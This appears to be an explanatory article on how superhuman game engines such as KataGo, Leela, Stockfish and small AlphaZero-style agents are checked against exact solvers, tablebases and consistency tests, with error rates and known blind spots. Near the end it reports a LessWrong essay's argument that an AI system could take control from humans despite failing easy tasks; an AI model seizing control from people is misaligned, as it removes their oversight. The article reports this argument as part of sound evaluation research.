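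Few other superhuman systems could have an equivalent of a tablebase. Driving and medicine don't have a complete set of exact rules from which a computer could work backwards. Short proofs seem more promising because they don't have to cover every situation. In mathematics, a person or a program can check a proof that neither could have found. A simple calculation of a self-driving car's stopping distance can show that a particular speed is unsafe, provided the assumptions about the brakes and the road are correct.

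Consistency checks can also work outside chess. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* applies them to forecasting. A model that gives Argentina a 50 per cent chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least that chance of getting through the group stage. The researchers found that GPT-4 sometimes forecast sports records that got worse over time, which is impossible.

### KataGo in Go endgames

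Go has no tablebases because the board fills up with stones instead of emptying. But late in a game, safe groups of stones may divide the board into regions that don't affect each other. A program can then analyse each region separately and calculate the best order to play in them. Müller's solver uses this method and can handle problems with solutions more than 60 moves long.

Husna and Müller used it to test KataGo on problems from a mathematics book by Elwyn Berlekamp and David Wolfe. There are 22 original problems, all with White to play and win by half a point, and 22 modified versions with clearer boundaries between the regions. They generated more positions by having the solver play out nine of the modified problems, and took others from a set of simplified versions of one large problem. The table shows how often KataGo's strong network found a correct move.

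| Problems | Number | No search | 100 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 22 | 58.2% | 73.6% |
| Modified | 22 | 61.8% | 77.3% |
| Positions from perfect games | 126 | 94.3% | 98.3% |
| Simplified versions of one problem | 371 | 99.6% | 99.7% |

The same engine with the same amount of search therefore scored from 74 to almost 100 per cent. The harder problems often have only one or two correct moves, while many of the others have four to ten.

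The researchers then had KataGo play White against the solver from 120 of the positions in the perfect games. White could win from all of them, but KataGo lost 11. (KataGo used 500 simulations per move according to the paper, but 100 according to Müller's slides.) A success rate of 91 per cent for whole games is compatible with a higher rate for single moves, because one mistake is enough to lose a half-point win. The 11 losses are not independent, because the positions come from only nine games, and positions from the same game contain many of the same regions.

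In one of the original problems, KataGo didn't find the only winning move even after 200,000 simulations. Its policy network gave that move a probability of 10 per cent and three losing moves 35, 17 and 11 per cent. The search switched between the three losing moves. KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 30 to 34 per cent, although correct play guaranteed a win.

More search didn't reliably help on the other problems either. As the researchers increased the limit from 100 to 102,400 simulations, the strong network's success rate rose and then fell. In one case KataGo found a winning move after 1,600 simulations but later replaced it with a losing one. In chess, Haque and colleagues had found that a deep enough search eventually corrected this kind of error in the endgames they analysed. The Go results were different, even though the two engines have very similar designs.

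Husna and Müller trace some of the mistakes to long corridors of empty points where several moves have nearly equal values. KataGo often captures something immediately, even when another move is worth slightly more. This is a weakness, but the problems were composed so that tiny differences decide the game, so the results don't show how often KataGo loses a winning position in an ordinary endgame.

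### Connect Four and Chomp

In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) trained AlphaZero-style agents on two games small enough to solve. In Connect Four, the agents' moves matched the solver's choice 78.5 per cent of the time in 60 games of self-play and 58.9 per cent of the time in 56 positions reached by random moves.

The other 21.5 per cent of the self-play moves weren't necessarily mistakes. The solver gives higher scores to faster wins and slower losses, so a move that wins more slowly than it could counts as a failure to match. In one game that the researchers print, eight of the first 32 moves differ from the solver's choice, but only five change the true value. The Alberta chess studies would have counted only those five.

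The agents are also much smaller than Leela. The networks for Chomp have nine blocks of layers with 128 channels each, while the strong Leela network in Haque's test had 30 blocks with 384 channels, or roughly thirty times as many adjustable values in the blocks. The Connect Four agents trained on 14,000 games per run, whereas Müller says that programs like Leela learn from millions. The Connect Four agents often missed the winning first move, which is to start in the centre column. These agents don't seem to be superhuman, although Kong and colleagues present their work as a study of the difference between superhuman and perfect play.

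We can learn more about the two arguments from their results for Chomp. Chomp starts with a rectangular grid. Players take turns choosing a square and removing it together with everything below it and to its right, and whoever has to take the top-left square loses. On a square grid, the first player can win easily by first taking the square diagonally next to the top-left one, which leaves one row and one column of equal length. The first player then answers each move in the row with the same move in the column, and vice versa.

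In the researchers' published games on 9×9 and 10×10 grids, the agent found the winning move every time there was one. The simple strategy that wins on square grids no longer works when the grid has one extra column. The agents found a winning move in 61 per cent of the positions that had one on a 9×10 grid, and in 47 per cent on a 10×11 grid. A tester who knew only the easy proof for square grids would have concluded that the agents played perfectly.

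Kong and colleagues then added the solver's best moves to the training. The table shows how often the resulting agents found a winning move.

| Grid | In self-play games | In positions after random moves |
|---|---|---|
| 9×10 | 1,065 of 1,123 | 34 of 34 |
| 10×11 | 793 of 793 | 29 of 35 |

A perfect score in one set of positions did not guarantee a perfect score in another set from the same game. On the larger grid, the agents played 60 games without a mistake but failed in six of the 35 random positions. Kong and colleagues suggest that the agents had little practice with such positions because perfect games never lead to them. On the smaller grid, the agents did better in the random positions than in their own games. The random samples are small, and the researchers warn against applying their results to other games.

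### How much a known blind spot matters

Müller ends his talk by asking whether there is "a lesson for other applications where strong guarantees of correctness are needed", such as medicine and safety-critical engineering. Husna and Müller's paper mentions self-driving cars, where even a tiny mistake can have serious consequences. Leela made 46 mistakes, or about one in 34,000 positions. A system with the same error rate that made ten decisions a second would make a mistake about once an hour.

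Three points make these error rates less alarming. A car can often correct a bad decision a moment later, whereas a perfect opponent would punish a chess mistake every time. The tests used difficult problems or very short searches. And an engine can use exact knowledge wherever it exists, as Stockfish does when it loads tablebases. But these points don't provide the guarantee that Müller asks for. His studies didn't test medical or driving systems, so they don't measure how often one would fail, but they do show that excellent results against humans and other programs aren't enough to rule out failures.

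*Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)*, a LessWrong essay, draws a different lesson from the same kind of evidence. Its main example is a fortress that a beginner can recognise as a draw but Stockfish scores as a win, even though Stockfish would easily beat any human in a match. The author concludes that an AI system could take control from humans while still failing at tasks they find easy, so people shouldn't take comfort from such failures.

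A commenter replied that someone could probably fix this weakness in a slightly weaker version of Stockfish. The author answered that the flaw is more fundamental because engines evaluate positions piece by piece, while humans see them as a whole. The AlphaZero training experiment partly supports both views, because practice helped with familiar fortresses but hardly helped with an unfamiliar kind.

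The essay is right that a blind spot is poor evidence of weakness in ordinary play. Match results already include any points lost to the blind spot, and Stockfish loses a negligible number that way against humans. But those results reflect only how often normal opponents happen to exploit it. Husna and Müller cite Wang and colleagues, who trained opponents specifically to exploit KataGo's weaknesses. These opponents won more than 99 per cent of their games against KataGo without search, and more than 97 per cent when it used some search.

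KataGo's best-known weakness is that it misjudges groups of stones that form a closed loop. According to Go Magic, Wu says that adding examples of such groups to the training data corrected the vast majority of the errors, but that "needle-in-a-haystack weaknesses" remain. He thinks the network learns rules that work for ordinary groups and applies them to loops, where they fail. Humans can also misjudge these shapes at first, but they usually understand them after a few examples.

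A fortress is less useful to an attacker because it normally saves only half a point for a player who was losing, and that player first has to survive long enough to build it. Nakamura's win against Rybka shows that an opponent can sometimes gain more, but it isn't known whether a current engine would overreach in the same way.

The essay's argument also matters less to people who use Stockfish for analysis, because they want to know whether its evaluation of a particular position is right. If that position looks like a fortress, Stockfish's record against humans is a poor reason to believe a score of +3.00.
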